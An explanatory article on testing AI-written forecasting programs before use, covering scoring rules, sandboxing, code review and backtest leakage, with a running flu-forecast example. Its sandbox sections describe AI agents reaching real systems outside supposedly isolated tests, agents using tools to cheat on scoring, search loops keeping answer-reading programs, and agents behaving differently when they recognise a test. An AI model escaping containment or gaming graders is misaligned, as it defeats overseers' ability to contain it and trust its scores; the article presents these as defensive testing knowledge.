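# Testing AI-generated prediction procedures before anyone relies on them

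## Prediction procedures, their scores and the ways they can affect the world

A prediction procedure is a fixed program, statistical model or set of instructions that takes data and returns a prediction, usually a probability or a range. Weather services, hospitals and insurers have relied on such procedures for decades, and until recently people wrote nearly all of them. An AI system can now write a procedure, or train it if it is a statistical model. The AI system that writes or trains a procedure is called its generator.

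Because a procedure stays fixed once it exists, people can test it before anyone relies on it. They can read its code, run it on an isolated computer, compare its answers with past events, or record its forecasts and wait for the outcomes. These tests differ in what they can establish and in how much they let an unproven procedure affect the outside world.

### How an AI system produces a procedure

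Many generators are built around a large language model, a program trained on large amounts of text that can also write computer code. *EvoMaestro* (Liang, He and colleagues, 2026) describes a four-stage loop shared by all existing systems that use language models to evolve programs. The system keeps a population of candidate programs. It picks some as parents, usually favouring high scorers. The language model edits a parent's code or combines the ideas of several parents into a new program. A user-supplied evaluation function then runs and scores the new program, which joins the population with its score. The loop repeats until time runs out, a candidate reaches a target score or the population hits a size limit.

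Versions of the loop differ mainly in how they choose what to develop next. AlphaEvolve, a Google DeepMind system, builds later programs from the higher-scoring offspring (*Mathematical exploration and discovery at scale*, 2025). The system described in *An AI system to help scientists write expert-level empirical software* (Aygün, Belyaeva and colleagues, 2025) uses a tree search to decide which candidates to pursue.

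*EVIL* (Berghaus, 2026) used such a loop to write short Python functions for several tasks, including predicting the time and type of the next event in a sequence. The starting program returned the most common event type and the median gap between past events. Two OpenAI models then edited it over 100 rounds, which took about 15 minutes and cost under $1. The final function tabulated how often each type of event follows each other type, and predicted timing by combining recent gaps with the average gap after the latest type. It uses ordinary arithmetic that a person can read. On a hospital dataset not used in the search, the function predicted the next event type correctly 87.8% of the time, compared with 85.5% for the best of the neural networks trained on that dataset, though two of those networks predicted timing better.

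A prediction procedure carries different risks from the model that wrote it. A large language model can write almost any program, including some that nobody asked for. The function that Berghaus ended up with only turns event histories into guesses. People who confuse the two may fear a table of averages because a powerful model wrote it, or trust the model because the tables it wrote have turned out harmless.

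The search loop runs every candidate program automatically, before anyone has read it, so an unsafe program could do damage during the search. Liang and colleagues therefore list safe execution among the conditions for using the method, along with a score that a computer can calculate and that is reliable enough to guide the search.

A procedure can also be something other than code, such as a page of forecasting instructions for a language model. The model that follows the instructions is then part of the procedure, so a tester has to keep its version fixed too.

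### Five hundred flu programs

Suppose that an AI system writes 500 programs to forecast flu in one region. Every Monday, each program takes in the hospital data available that day and returns the probability that flu admissions will be higher next week than this week. At the speed and price that Berghaus gives, 500 separate runs, done one after another on one machine, would take a little over five days and cost less than $500, assuming that flu programs evolve at least that fast.

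Real forecasters answer a very similar question. Every week during flu season, the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC), the US public health agency, combines flu forecasts from outside teams. The CDC's *Forecasts of Flu Hospital Admissions* (2026) reports that 36 modelling groups contributed 46 forecasts in mid-November 2026. The combined forecast was that weekly hospital admissions would probably increase nationally, and that there would likely be 8,300 to 34,400 admissions in the week ending November 28.

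According to the same page, American hospitals must report flu admissions weekly, but in 30 states fewer than 80% of hospitals had sent complete data for the latest week. Late reports can turn an apparent fall into a rise. So the tester of the 500 programs specifies in advance which data release will settle each question, such as the one published four weeks after the end of the week being predicted.

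### Running, grading and acting

The word "testing" can cover three different things a person does with one of these programs. Running it means executing the code, so that on Monday morning the program takes in the counts and prints 0.62. Grading it means comparing that number with what happened, which takes a few seconds of arithmetic once the data that settle the outcome are released. Acting on it means doing something differently because of the number, as when a hospital manager postpones routine operations to free up beds.

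A prediction program can be graded without anyone acting on its predictions. Flu admissions will go up or down whether or not a program printed 0.62 on a locked computer, and for past weeks the outcome is already in a file. The program can be wrong every week for a year without hurting anyone, provided that nobody uses it. Many other inventions can't be tested without being used. Nobody can find out whether a new drug lowers blood pressure in people without giving it to some people, so the test itself might do harm.

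The American flu programme keeps forecasting, grading and use fairly separate in practice. The CDC's *FluSight 2023-2024 Evaluation* covers a season in which outside teams ran their own models and submitted forecasts each week from October to the start of May. The forecasts were graded after the season against admissions data published on May 3, 2024. The CDC itself used a combined forecast to inform its view of the season and its public messages. Teams stated beforehand whether a model should be included in that combination, so a model could in principle be graded without contributing to the official forecast.

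### The routes of exposure

Exposure is any route by which a procedure under test can affect the world. One route is the side effects of running it. A program uses memory and processor time and may write files, and a flu program that fetches its own data sends requests to someone else's server. Most of these effects are trivial, but code with a bug or a hidden purpose can delete records or copy them elsewhere. Karnofsky and Tallinn (2011) debated whether a very powerful predictor would be safe if it only printed answers. Tallinn's first worry was the process of computing those answers.

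Predictions can also affect the world through the people who read them, who change what they do without anyone having planned it. A parent who sees a 90% chance of rising hospital admissions may take the children for a flu shot that afternoon. Any public forecast can affect its readers this way as soon as it appears.

The remaining way a prediction procedure can affect the world is through decisions based on its output, such as a nursing roster based on a forecast. These decisions can be automated. For example, a script can order antiviral drugs whenever a program returns more than 0.8, without anyone seeing the prediction.

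The main types of test leave these routes open to different degrees. All but one run the program, which requires a sandbox, a restricted computing environment meant to stop the code from reaching anything outside it.

| Test | What the tester does | Side effects of running | People reading the output | Decisions based on it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reading the code | Studies the program without executing it | None | No output exists | None |
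| Isolated running | Executes it in a sandbox and watches what it does | Whatever gets past the sandbox | Testers | None, if testers keep the output to themselves |
| Backtest | Asks about past events, giving the program only what was known before each one | Same | Testers, about weeks already over | Too late for those weeks |
| Invented data | Feeds it artificial cases with answers that the tester has set | Same | Testers, about weeks that never happened | Nothing real to decide |
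| Consistency check | Asks related questions and checks whether the answers can all be right together | Same | Testers, sometimes about the future | None, if testers keep the answers to themselves |
| Sealed live forecast | Records forecasts of coming events and hides them until grading | Same, plus whatever leaves through the live data connection | Nobody who could act, until grading | None while the seal holds |

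The column for side effects deserves the most attention because a weak sandbox undermines every test below the first row, however carefully the tester handles the output. The column for readers is less critical. Somebody usually sees the predictions eventually, and the danger depends on whether that person can still act on them. Nobody can still act on a "forecast" for a week in January 2019, for example.

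After a good score, people will normally decide whether to adopt the program. They make that decision after the test and base it on the score, so it doesn't give the individual predictions any influence during the test.

### Scoring a probability

Grading a probability forecast requires a rule that turns the stated probability and the outcome into a number, because a program that returns 0.6 for a rise in admissions is neither right nor wrong if they rise. The Brier score averages the squared difference between the probability and the outcome over all the questions, counting the outcome as 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not. Lower scores are better. A perfect forecaster gets 0, and a program that always returns 0.5 gets 0.25 whatever happens.

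Say that the true chance of a rise next week is 0.6. A program that returns 0.6 scores 0.4² = 0.16 if admissions rise and 0.6² = 0.36 if they do not, so its expected score is

0.6 × 0.16 + 0.4 × 0.36 = 0.24.

A program that returns 0.7 scores 0.09 or 0.49, and its expected score is

0.6 × 0.09 + 0.4 × 0.49 = 0.25.

The exaggeration worsens the score by 0.01 on average. In any single week, though, the program that exaggerates has a 60% chance of scoring better than the accurate one, because it does so whenever admissions rise. The accurate program's advantage shows only in the average over many weeks.

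The same thing holds for any numbers. If the true chance is q and the program returns p, the expected Brier score is

q(1 − p)² + (1 − q)p² = (p − q)² + q(1 − q).

The term q(1 − q) measures how uncertain the event itself is, and the program's output does not affect it. The other term is zero when p equals q and positive otherwise, so it is always best to report the true chance.

A scoring rule is proper if a forecaster expects the best score by reporting its true belief. In scoringrules' *The theory of proper scoring rules*, lower scores are better, so the true distribution of the outcome minimises the expected score under a proper rule. The rule is strictly proper if no other forecast does equally well. Gneiting and Raftery (2005), in *Strictly Proper Scoring Rules, Prediction, and Estimation*, write scores as rewards, so the true distribution maximises the expected score, but the definitions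 are otherwise the same.

The logarithmic score, like the Brier score, is a proper scoring rule. *Proper scoring rules for estimation and forecast evaluation* (2025) reports that the public forecasting site Good Judgment Open uses the Brier score and that another, Metaculus, uses the logarithmic score. The logarithmic score depends only on the probability the forecaster gave to what actually happened, and it penalizes misplaced certainty much more heavily. A program that returns 0 for an event that then occurs gets an infinite penalty under the logarithmic score, while the maximum Brier penalty is 1.

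Some natural rules are improper, such as grading by the plain distance between forecast and outcome, without squaring it. Lower scores are better under this rule. If the true chance is 0.6, returning 0.6 has an expected score of 0.48, while returning 1 has an expected score of 0.40, so the rule rewards false certainty. A human forecaster might still report 0.6, but a generator's loop that used plain distance as its evaluation function would tend to discard programs that return 0.6 and keep the ones that return 1. Gneiting and Raftery use weather forecasts for the Pacific Northwest to show how appealing but improper rules cause trouble with real data.

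### Calibration, and why it is not enough

Calibration is agreement between stated probabilities and observed frequencies. If a program is well calibrated, admissions rose in about 70% of the weeks for which it returned 0.7. The equivalent for ranges, which the CDC calls coverage, is how often the range contained the value that hospitals eventually reported. A 95% range should contain it about 95% of the time.

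A program can easily be calibrated and still be useless. If admissions rise in 40% of weeks over the whole year, a program that prints 0.4 every Monday without looking at any data is perfectly calibrated, but a hospital would learn nothing from it. A program that returns 0.7 in two weeks out of five and 0.2 in the other three is also perfectly calibrated if admissions rise in 70% and 20% of those weeks, respectively. The overall rate is still 40%, but this program separates the weeks when admissions are more likely to rise from the weeks when they are less likely to. The constant program lacks this sharpness, which Gneiting and Raftery define as the concentration of the forecasts. On their account, a good forecaster is as sharp as possible while staying calibrated.

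Unlike calibration, the Brier score reflects the difference between the two programs. The constant program averages 0.4 × 0.6 = 0.24. The sharper one averages 0.21 over the weeks when it returned 0.7 and 0.16 over the weeks when it returned 0.2, for an overall average of 0.18.

Whether a score of 0.18 is good depends on how hard the question was, so forecasters often report a skill score, which is the share of the gap between a reference forecast's score and a perfect score that a procedure closes. With the constant program as the reference, the sharper program has a skill of (0.24 − 0.18) / 0.24 = 0.25. A program with negative skill did worse than the reference. Gneiting and Raftery point out that skill scores are generally improper even when the underlying scoring rule is proper, though for the Brier score the gain from gaming them fades as the number of independent forecasts grows. They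 also insist that scores are directly comparable only over the same set of situations. All 500 flu programs should forecast the same weeks, since a program that skips the turn of the season avoids some of the hardest questions.

The choice of reference matters as much as the scoring formula. The CDC compared its 2023–24 entrants with a baseline that carries the latest count forward, and nine of the contributed models did worse than the baseline. For the flu programs, a constant 0.4 is too easy to beat. A program that had learned only when flu season occurs would beat it by a wide margin, yet give a hospital no information beyond last year's chart. A harder reference would return, for each calendar week, the share of past years in which admissions rose that week.

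## Reading the procedure and running it in isolation

How much a reviewer learns from reading a program depends mostly on how the program is built. Suppose that one of the 500 flu programs is this short Python function:

```
def chance_of_rise(counts, usual):
    growth = counts[-1] / max(counts[-2], 1)
    p = 0.5 * usual + 0.4 * (growth - 0.5)
    return min(max(p, 0.01), 0.99)
```

The function takes the list of weekly admissions and the share of past years in which admissions rose in the same calendar week. It divides the latest count by the previous week's, mixes that ratio with the historical share, and limits the output to between 0.01 and 0.99. If admissions rose from 1,000 to 1,300 and the historical share is 0.5, it returns 0.57.

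### What a reader can establish

A reviewer can check in a few minutes what running the function could put at risk. The function uses two inputs. It contains no command that opens a file or a network connection, and it imports no library that might do so. It has no loops, so it finishes after a few arithmetic steps. The last line keeps the output in range. Without it, a week in which admissions tripled would give a probability of 1.25.

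A careful reviewer would also find that the function mishandles missing counts. Data tools often mark a missing count with a special value called "not a number", and testing whether that value is larger or smaller than anything else always gives false. Python's max keeps its first item unless a later one is larger, so the last line leaves the missing value unchanged and the function returns "not a number". Writing max(0.01, p) instead would turn the missing count into a forecast of 0.01, which is arguably worse because it looks like a confident prediction that admissions will not rise. The program should check for missing counts and return no forecast if it finds any.

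Reading the code also shows which method a program uses. Aygün and colleagues asked their system to rebuild published methods and to combine pairs of them. They checked by hand that the COVID-19 forecasting programs followed the instructions and that the combined programs contained elements of both original methods. Details of the code can also point to weaknesses. One preset configuration of their general-purpose forecaster had a feature for public holidays in the US, Germany, China, Britain, Canada and Australia, so a reader can guess that the program may do worse on Brazilian shop sales.

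Some programs are hard to understand by reading them. Code can build a command from pieces of text and then run it, so the command appears nowhere in the file. More generally, Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no method can decide, for every possible program, whether it will ever finish. Neither problem matters much to someone with 500 candidates, who can discard any program the reviewers can't follow and replace it for about a dollar at the prices Berghaus reported.

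The main difficulty is the amount of reading. At an hour per program, 500 programs would take one person more than 12 weeks. If each program came from its own search of 100 rounds, with one program added per round, the searches would also have executed about 50,000 candidates. People can read the final programs, but an automatic check has to screen the other candidates.

### Automatic analysis and restricted languages

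Static analysis means automatically examining code without running it. A simple version rejects any program that uses a library or command not on an approved list.

More elaborate analysis can find mistakes that would spoil later tests. In *Data Leakage in Notebooks*, Yang, Brower-Sinning and colleagues (2022) built a tool that looks for data leakage, which in their work means that test data have influenced a model's training. They illustrate the problem with 200 rows of random numbers, each with 10,000 columns and a random label. Their example code picks the 25 columns that best match the labels across all the rows before setting some rows aside for testing. Because the labels are random, the model's true accuracy is about 50%, but it scores 76% on the test.

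The tool follows each dataset through the code. It distinguishes operations that handle each row separately, such as replacing a gap with a fixed value, from operations that combine rows, such as taking an average. It reports a leak if an operation combines training rows with test rows and the result is used in training. It also reports test rows that reappear in the training data, and repeated use of the same test data without a fresh set for the final check. Yang and colleagues put its accuracy at 92.9%. The tool found leaks in nearly 30% of more than 100,000 public notebooks (documents that mix code with its results). *LeakageDetector 2.0* (2025) describes an extension for the code editor VS Code that detects such leaks and helps correct them, partly with advice from a language model.

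Yang and colleagues' tool does not cover leaks that depend on the meaning of the data, and one of these is a serious risk for flu forecasts. If a developer splits the weeks at random, the weeks on either side of a test week end up in the training data, and a model can estimate the test week's value from them. The code for a random split looks normal, so only someone who knows that the rows are consecutive weeks will see the error. That person also has to read the training code, since the finished program contains no trace of the split.

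A restricted language makes many dangerous programs impossible to write. Starlark, a reduced dialect of Python that Google developed for configuring software builds, has no open-ended loops and does not let a function call itself, so every program finishes eventually. Nested loops can still make a program run for years, so the tester also needs a time limit. A Starlark program can't open a file or a connection unless the software around it supplies a command to do so.

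Restriction means that the generator can't use its usual libraries, but work by Aygün and colleagues suggests that the loss in performance can be modest. They first had their system write a separate program for each dataset in a forecasting benchmark, using the full range of Python libraries, and the results beat every entry on the leaderboard of May 18, 2025. They then asked for a single program that would handle all the datasets with only basic libraries, and they describe the result as highly competitive on the May leaderboard. The two tasks differed in more than the libraries, so the comparison is rough.

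### What a formal proof covers

A formal proof establishes a property for every input in a stated set, and software can check each step. Someone could prove that chance_of_rise returns a number from 0.01 to 0.99 for any list of at least two finite, non-negative counts and any historical share between 0 and 1. They could also prove that a higher latest count never lowers the forecast if the other inputs stay the same, because growth increases with the latest count, p increases with growth, and cutting off the extremes never reverses the order.

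In the first statement, "finite" excludes the missing count that breaks the function, and "at least two" excludes a new hospital with one week of data. The proof doesn't cover those cases, so the tester has to put a check in front of the program that rejects such inputs. The proof also depends on Python and the processor working as specified.

No proof about the code alone can show that admissions rise in 57% of the weeks for which the function returns 0.57. That depends on viruses, people and hospital reporting, so any proof of accuracy has to assume something about them. For example, conformal prediction uses a forecaster's past errors to set the width of its ranges. Its 90% ranges are proven to contain the outcome at least 90% of the time if past and future cases are exchangeable, meaning that they were equally likely to arrive in any order. Flu weeks are not exchangeable, because admissions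 climb in one month and peak in the next, and a new strain can produce a winter unlike any on record. Statisticians have versions of the method for data that change over time, but those rest on other assumptions or give weaker guarantees.

### From 200 lines to billions of weights

A neural network combines its inputs with many numbers called weights, which training has adjusted to fit past data. For a plain network that returns one probability, the questions about exposure are hardly more difficult to answer than for a 200-line program. The network performs a fixed amount of arithmetic, opens no files and usually ends with a function that maps the result to a number from 0 to 1. The reviewer reads the short program that applies the weights and treats the weights as data. A common Python format for storing weights can execute commands when someone loads the file, so the tester should insist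 on a format that holds only numbers.

A reader can trace the 0.57 above to a 30% rise in admissions and a historical share of one half. In a model with billions of weights, the reason for a forecast is lost, because the equivalent explanation is a list of billions of multiplications. Software can prove useful bounds on the outputs of small networks, but the computation required grows so fast with network size that it can prove very little about the largest ones.

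Interpretability research tries to explain what a network has learned and why it behaves as it does. In *Understanding AI from the Inside*, Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) survey the branch that studies internal mechanisms. They describe a gap between what models can do and what people understand about how they do it, and warn that it may widen as models grow. They also consider it unclear whether current methods can catch the important failures that behavioural tests miss.

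Researchers have made some progress with forecasting models. In *What LLM Forecasters Know but Don't Say*, Sarfati, Tiwari and colleagues (2026) studied a language model with about 8 billion weights that answers questions about news events after reading a set of articles. They trained probes, which are small classifiers that use the model's internal activity to estimate whether its answer is right. The model was overconfident, and when it stated about 93% confidence, it was right only 70% of the time. The average gap between confidence and accuracy was 0.093 for the model's own statements and 0.044 for the probe. On questions from Al Jazeera, a source outside the training data, the probe's gap widened to 0.140, which was still smaller than the model's 0.178.

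Other experiments by Sarfati and colleagues suggest that a reviewer may not be able to treat the reasoning this kind of model writes before answering as if it were source code. They removed one article at a time and repeated the forecast. In 460 cases the stated probability moved by more than five percentage points, but in 107 of those (23%) the written reasoning changed no more than it would between two runs on the same articles. The probe moved in the same direction as the forecast in 78.5% of the 107 cases. On 67% of the test questions, a larger model forced to answer immediately, without any reasoning, gave the same answer that it most often gave after reasoning.

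The written reasoning was a better guide to what influenced the forecast when the researchers planted a misleading article. The model accepted the false evidence and cited it on 81% of questions, and accepted it without mentioning it on only 2.5%. So the reasoning is worth reading, but a reviewer can't rely on it to list everything that influenced a forecast.

Probes also can't replace readable code. Training one requires hundreds or thousands of questions with known outcomes, and the probe estimates whether an answer is right without explaining the answer. The work comes from Goodfire, an interpretability company, and Eternis, which developed the forecasting model, so an independent replication would be valuable. As of 2026, interpretability can help a tester pick out suspect forecasts, but a reviewer can't yet use it to learn as much about a large network as they could learn about chance_of_rise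 by reading its code for ten minutes.

### Running a program in isolation

Reviewers miss things, so every program should run in a sandbox that allows only what forecasting requires, including the candidates that a search discards before anyone reads them. A program that forecasts flu, for example, needs only a table of past counts, a few seconds of processor time and a way to return one number.

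*The Inspect Sandboxing Toolkit*, from the UK government's AI Security Institute, divides isolation into limits on tools, protection of the host machine and control of the network. It applies this division to AI agents, which are models that can take actions such as running commands. Agents often need some freedom in all three areas, but a flu program can run under the strictest setting in each.

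The tester can check most of the measures below by writing a small program designed to misbehave, running it in the sandbox before any real candidate, and confirming that the program fails.

**The sandbox has no network connection.** This prevents a program from sending data out, interfering with other people's computers or downloading the outcomes it is meant to predict. A separate script, written by the tester, fetches the hospital data and copies it into the sandbox. CAISI, the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation, has adopted fully offline testing for AI agents that write code. To check that the sandbox is offline, the tester sets up a server outside it, runs a program inside that tries to contact the server, and reads the server's log. An error message inside the sandbox doesn't prove that the connection is blocked, because a request can get out even if the reply never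 comes back.

All 500 programs read the same table of admissions. If one fills in a missing count and saves the file, it changes the forecasts of every program that runs after it. To check that the file is read-only, the tester runs a program that tries to change one count, then compares the file's checksum, a short code calculated from the whole file, with the checksum from before the run.

**Limits on time and memory** stop an endless loop from holding up the queue and a program that uses too much memory from crashing the machine. Aygün and colleagues found that scores levelled off after 300 to 1,000 programs per search, so a single stuck program can waste a lot of time. To check the limits, the tester runs one program that loops forever and another that keeps requesting memory. The sandbox should end both at the limit and carry on with the next program. The tester also needs a rule for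 any forecast missing because a program was stopped, such as counting it as 0.5, so that all programs are graded on the same weeks.

Restricting a program's output to a probability rounded to two decimals limits what else it can convey. A program that can print anything might print a persuasive paragraph, or a command that the next piece of software executes. A rounded probability has only 101 possible values, which is less than seven bits of information. A probability at full computer precision could carry more than 50 bits, enough to encode a short password. Rounding has little effect on accuracy. If a program would otherwise return the exact true chance, rounding worsens the expected Brier score by at most 0.005² = 0.000025.

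Each submission of COVID-19 forecasts in Aygün and colleagues' study contained 4,784 numbers, covering 52 states and territories, four weeks and 23 points of each predicted distribution. Even at that size, software can reject a submission if a number is missing, negative or out of order. Before the first run, the tester gives the format checker for the flu programs a sentence, a missing value, the number 1.2 and a pair of numbers, and checks that it rejects all four.

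**Starting each run in a fresh environment** prevents a program from leaving anything behind for a later run. This is especially important in tests on past events. A program that receives the counts up to week 10 could save them and look up the answer when the tester later asks about week 9. The test program for this measure writes a file on its first run and searches for it on its second. The tester can also run the real programs on the same weeks in two different orders, with any random numbers held fixed, and check that the forecasts are identical. The sandbox's clock should be set to the Monday in question, because a program can also use the current date as an input.

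The program being tested should not have access to the grader, the software that compares forecasts with outcomes. A program that can write to the grader can change its own score, and one that can read the outcomes has no need to forecast. This can happen without anyone intending it, because a search that keeps whatever scores well will keep a program that happens to read a file of answers. Agents can also cheat more actively, and CAISI lists their use of tools to do so among the difficulties of testing them. Its remedies include blocking changes to the files used in scoring, deleting files that reveal solutions, and adding checks that the agent does not know about.

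For the flu programs, the sandbox can return the program's prediction and shut down before the grader opens the outcomes. The tester runs a program in the sandbox that lists every file it can reach, then confirms that the list includes no outcomes or scores. The tester also needs to check the grader, and can do so with a program that always returns 0.5, since its Brier score must be exactly 0.25.

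### Keeping the generator separate

A fixed forecasting program is easier to contain than the AI that generated it because the tester knows in advance what the program needs and can block everything else. All of the program's possible actions are in its code before the run begins. If a connection fails, the program stops or goes on to the next line, whereas an AI with tools can read the error message and write a new command. UK AISI points out that it is hard to predict which tools an agent will need or how skilfully it will use them. An agent may also recognise that it is being tested and behave differently. The forecasting program can do this only if its code includes a check for test conditions, which a reviewer could find.

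A generator can legitimately use resources that its programs should never have. Aygün and colleagues' system could draw on research papers and search results when it wrote code, but the programs ran in a sandbox. If a generator and its programs run in the same environment, the programs have access to the generator's internet connection, passwords and files.

It is safer to let only text and scores pass between the generator and the grader. The generator writes a program, and automatic checks screen the text. A machine with no connection to the generator then runs the program, and the grader sends back a score. UK AISI separates agents in a similar way, running the model outside the sandbox while the testing software sends its commands in. Aygün and colleagues also returned output logs to their generator, which helps it fix errors but gives it more information about the test data. In the final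 test, the grader should send nothing back to the generator.

A sandbox cannot stop a program from using answers already stored in it. A generator with a search engine could look up last winter's admissions and write them into a program as a table of constants. The program would then run offline, open no forbidden files and score almost perfectly on last winter. A reviewer would probably notice a long table of dates and numbers in a 200-line program, but might not find the same information in a model with a billion weights.

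Some procedures need almost as much containment as a generator. The survey *LLM-based Agents for Forecasting and Prediction* (2026) covers both agents that write forecasting programs and agents that run code or query search engines while they forecast. An agent that searches the web every Monday can't run offline without a substitute for the web. The tester can restrict it to a few approved sites or give it a stored collection of articles, but a procedure that only reads a table of past admissions is much easier to isolate.

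### Testing the sandbox itself

Skilled people can be wrong about whether a sandbox is closed. In the summer of 2026, Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* and OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* reported that AI agents had reached other organisations' real computer systems during security tests that staff had believed to be isolated. These were capable agents that the developers had told to attack practice targets, so the incidents are no evidence that a forecasting function like chance_of_rise would do anything similar.

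Anthropic said that carefully validating every internet path before the tests would have helped reveal the problem sooner. A month later, it acknowledged in *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) that it had relied largely on a single layer of defence. It now asks outside testers to verify the sandbox's configuration before every evaluation. It also asks them to let the model look for weaknesses in the sandbox first, under close supervision, without internet access and ideally inside a second sandbox. OpenAI had an incident even though it had tested its sandbox beforehand, and it is now investing in continuous tests of its isolation.

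The tester of the flu programs should run the misbehaving programs at the start of every session and after every software update. Those programs test only the escape routes that somebody thought of, so a second barrier is worth having. The forecasting programs are small, so all 500 can run on an old laptop with its network hardware removed, and someone can carry the data in and the forecasts out on a memory stick.

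## Testing on past events

In a backtest, the tester gives a program only the information that was available before a past event, records its prediction and compares it with what happened. A program that runs offline on a laptop can forecast last winter as easily as next winter. One program can forecast a whole flu season in under a minute.

The drawback of testing on past events, or backtesting, is that the outcomes already exist, whereas in a live test they haven't happened yet. The tester therefore has to keep information about the outcomes from reaching the program, the data it receives or the AI system that wrote it. When such information gets through, it is called leakage, and preventing it takes most of the effort in a backtest.

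### One winter, Monday by Monday

To test the 500 flu programs on the winter of 2024–25, the tester would follow these steps for each program:

1. Choose a cutoff date, such as Monday, November 18, 2024.
2. Copy into the sandbox the table of admissions that anyone could have downloaded that morning.
3. Run the program and store its probability where the program can't change it.
4. Grade the probability against the data release chosen in advance to settle the question.
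5. Move the cutoff to November 25 and repeat.

Continuing to early May gives 25 graded forecasts per program. If each run takes a second, all 500 programs finish in about three and a half hours.

Some programs also train on past weeks, and the tester has to retrain those at every cutoff, using only questions whose answers were known by then. If the release that settles a question comes four weeks after the end of the predicted week, the five most recent questions have no answer yet on any Monday.

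The cutoff also applies to summaries of past data. Suppose the tester calculates the historical share for chance_of_rise only once, from five years of data that include 2024. The outcome for November 2024 then moves the share by 0.2 and the forecast by 0.1, always toward the correct answer. Reading the function's code would not reveal the error, because it is in the table that the tester supplied.

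Moving the cutoff forward also avoids the leak that a random split of the weeks causes. With a fifth of the weeks held out at random, about 96% of the test weeks have at least one neighbouring week in the training data. Each row of a flu table lists recent counts as inputs and a coming count as the answer, so the answer for a test week can appear as an input in a training row. A program could score well by looking up that answer, but it would be useless for real forecasts because the coming week's count isn't in any table yet.

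### Admissions as first published

Late hospital reports create a less obvious leak. Suppose that on a Monday the table showed 1,000 admissions for one week and 850 for the next, and that late reports then raised those numbers to 1,020 and 1,100. With a historical share of 0.5, chance_of_rise returns 0.39 from the figures as first published and 0.48 from the revised ones. The revised figures are right for grading the prediction but wrong as inputs, because nobody had them that Monday.

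Using revised inputs can also change which program scores best. For example, a program might add 10% to the latest count because late reports usually raise it. It would do better than the other programs on real Mondays but worse in a backtest on revised data, so the tester would pick the wrong program.

The remedy is an archive of the data as they stood on each date. The Delphi group at Carnegie Mellon University keeps successive versions of many public health datasets. Where no archive exists, the tester can save a copy every Monday from now on. For older seasons, the tester can imitate the gaps by lowering the latest counts by the usual shortfall, though this does not reproduce weeks when the shortfall was unusual.

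Financial data can also be revised after the fact. In *Pitfalls in Evaluating Language Model Forecasters*, Paleka, Goel and colleagues (2025) note that the energy company Enron drastically changed its 1998–2001 earnings in 2002, and that many databases no longer hold the original numbers. A stock-picking program tested on those databases could avoid Enron in 2000 by using figures that no investor had at the time.

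### Columns filled in afterwards

In *Leakage and the reproducibility crisis in machine-learning-based science* (2023), the Princeton computer scientists Sayash Kapoor and Arvind Narayanan found reports of leakage in 17 fields, affecting 294 papers. They also examined civil war prediction, where several papers had reported that complex machine learning models far outperformed older statistical methods. After Kapoor and Narayanan corrected the errors, the complex models did not perform substantially better than logistic regression, a decades-old method.

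One type of leak in their survey comes from a column that people could fill in only after the event, or because of it. Their example is a model that predicted high blood pressure partly from whether the patient took drugs for it. A flu table might have a column that marks the start of the season. If officials record that date a month later, once the rise in admissions is beyond doubt, a program that reads the column in a backtest is using information about the rise that was not available when the season started.

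A tester can catch most of these leaks by storing a publication date with every value in the table and having the script that fills the sandbox drop anything dated after the cutoff. This works well for counts and columns, but much less well for procedures that read the news.

### Questions chosen with hindsight

The tester asks the same flu question every Monday, so nobody has to select questions. When the procedure is a language model with forecasting instructions, someone usually has to choose questions about politics, business or sport, and that person already knows the outcomes. Paleka and colleagues examined four published sets of such questions and found that which questions were chosen often revealed answers.

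The clearest example from Paleka and colleagues is a question someone could have asked in 2021 about whether Queen Elizabeth would live to be 100. A tester in 2025 knows that the answer is no and may include the question. But she would not have turned 100 until 2026, so nobody could have confirmed a "yes" by 2025. A forecaster that knows it is taking a backtest in 2025 can therefore work out the answer without knowing anything about her health. Similarly, if the backtest asks whether Sudan will have a civil war before 2036, the forecaster can infer that the answer is yes, because nobody could confirm a "no" until 2036. Paleka and colleagues estimate that at least 3.8% of the questions in one dataset and at least 10% in another had this flaw. They recommend keeping only questions for which the tester could have confirmed every possible answer by the time of the test.

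Other datasets contain questions that a language model wrote from old news articles. News reports mostly cover things that happened, and often things too odd for anyone to have asked about beforehand. One dataset included a question about whether someone would find a body in a trash can on a named block of a Detroit street in early November 2024. By one admittedly subjective estimate, nobody would have asked over 90% of that dataset's questions in advance. Even weak classifiers could get more than 80% of its yes-or-no questions right by using shortcuts in them. The bias also leaves some questions out. Journalists write less about a company after it closes, so a dataset built from later news is unlikely to include a question about its revenue in the following quarter, which would be zero.

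### Search results from after the cutoff

Many forecasting procedures search the web, and a tester who wants to backtest one may tell the search engine to return nothing published after the cutoff. Paleka and colleagues show several ways this fails. Site owners update pages without changing the date, and an old article can carry a new sidebar or comments. In one example, they searched for Nihon Hidankyo, the Japanese group that won the Nobel Peace Prize in October 2024, and limited the results to January through September of that year. The search returned a page dated January 14 that highlighted the prize.

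The ranking of search results can also leak information about later events, even if every page is old. Paleka and colleagues searched for "wuhan" with a date limit of December 2018, and the results prominently featured the city's virology institute, which became famous only with the COVID-19 pandemic. They can't prove that later events caused this ranking, but Google uses its current software even when a search is limited to older pages.

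Some researchers filter out pages that obviously contain later information. This helps, but it can also make the procedure look better than it is. An updated page may originally have pointed towards the wrong answer, so deleting it removes misleading evidence that a forecaster at the time would have had to deal with. A fixed collection of reliably dated articles avoids most of these problems, especially with a simple search tool that ranks articles by matching words and was not trained on later events, but the search results are worse.

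### Models that remember the outcome

A language model's training data may include information about the event used to test it. Developers usually publish a knowledge cutoff, the date when a model's training data are supposed to end. Later events may still be unsafe to use, although many testers treat them all as safe. Paleka and colleagues point out that developers publish the date to tell users when answers become unreliable, and that it may not account for data gathered later, such as people's ratings of the model's answers.

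One OpenAI model with a stated cutoff of October 2023 responded that it had no information about a meeting between Presidents Biden and Xi that year. When the researchers told it that its cutoff was November 2023, it gave the correct date, November 15. They caution that the answer may have been a guess, since newspapers were already discussing a November meeting in October. Instructions that a company adds to its model can also contain recent facts, such as who the president is. It is safest to use only events after the model's release, provided that neither the model nor its instructions have changed since, but this leaves very few events for testing a new model.

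Models trained on numbers can have the same problem. Aygün and colleagues tested their general-purpose forecaster on the GIFT-Eval benchmark. They note that the benchmark's organisers redefined one category of entries in August 2025 because test data had leaked widely into models trained on a large shared dataset.

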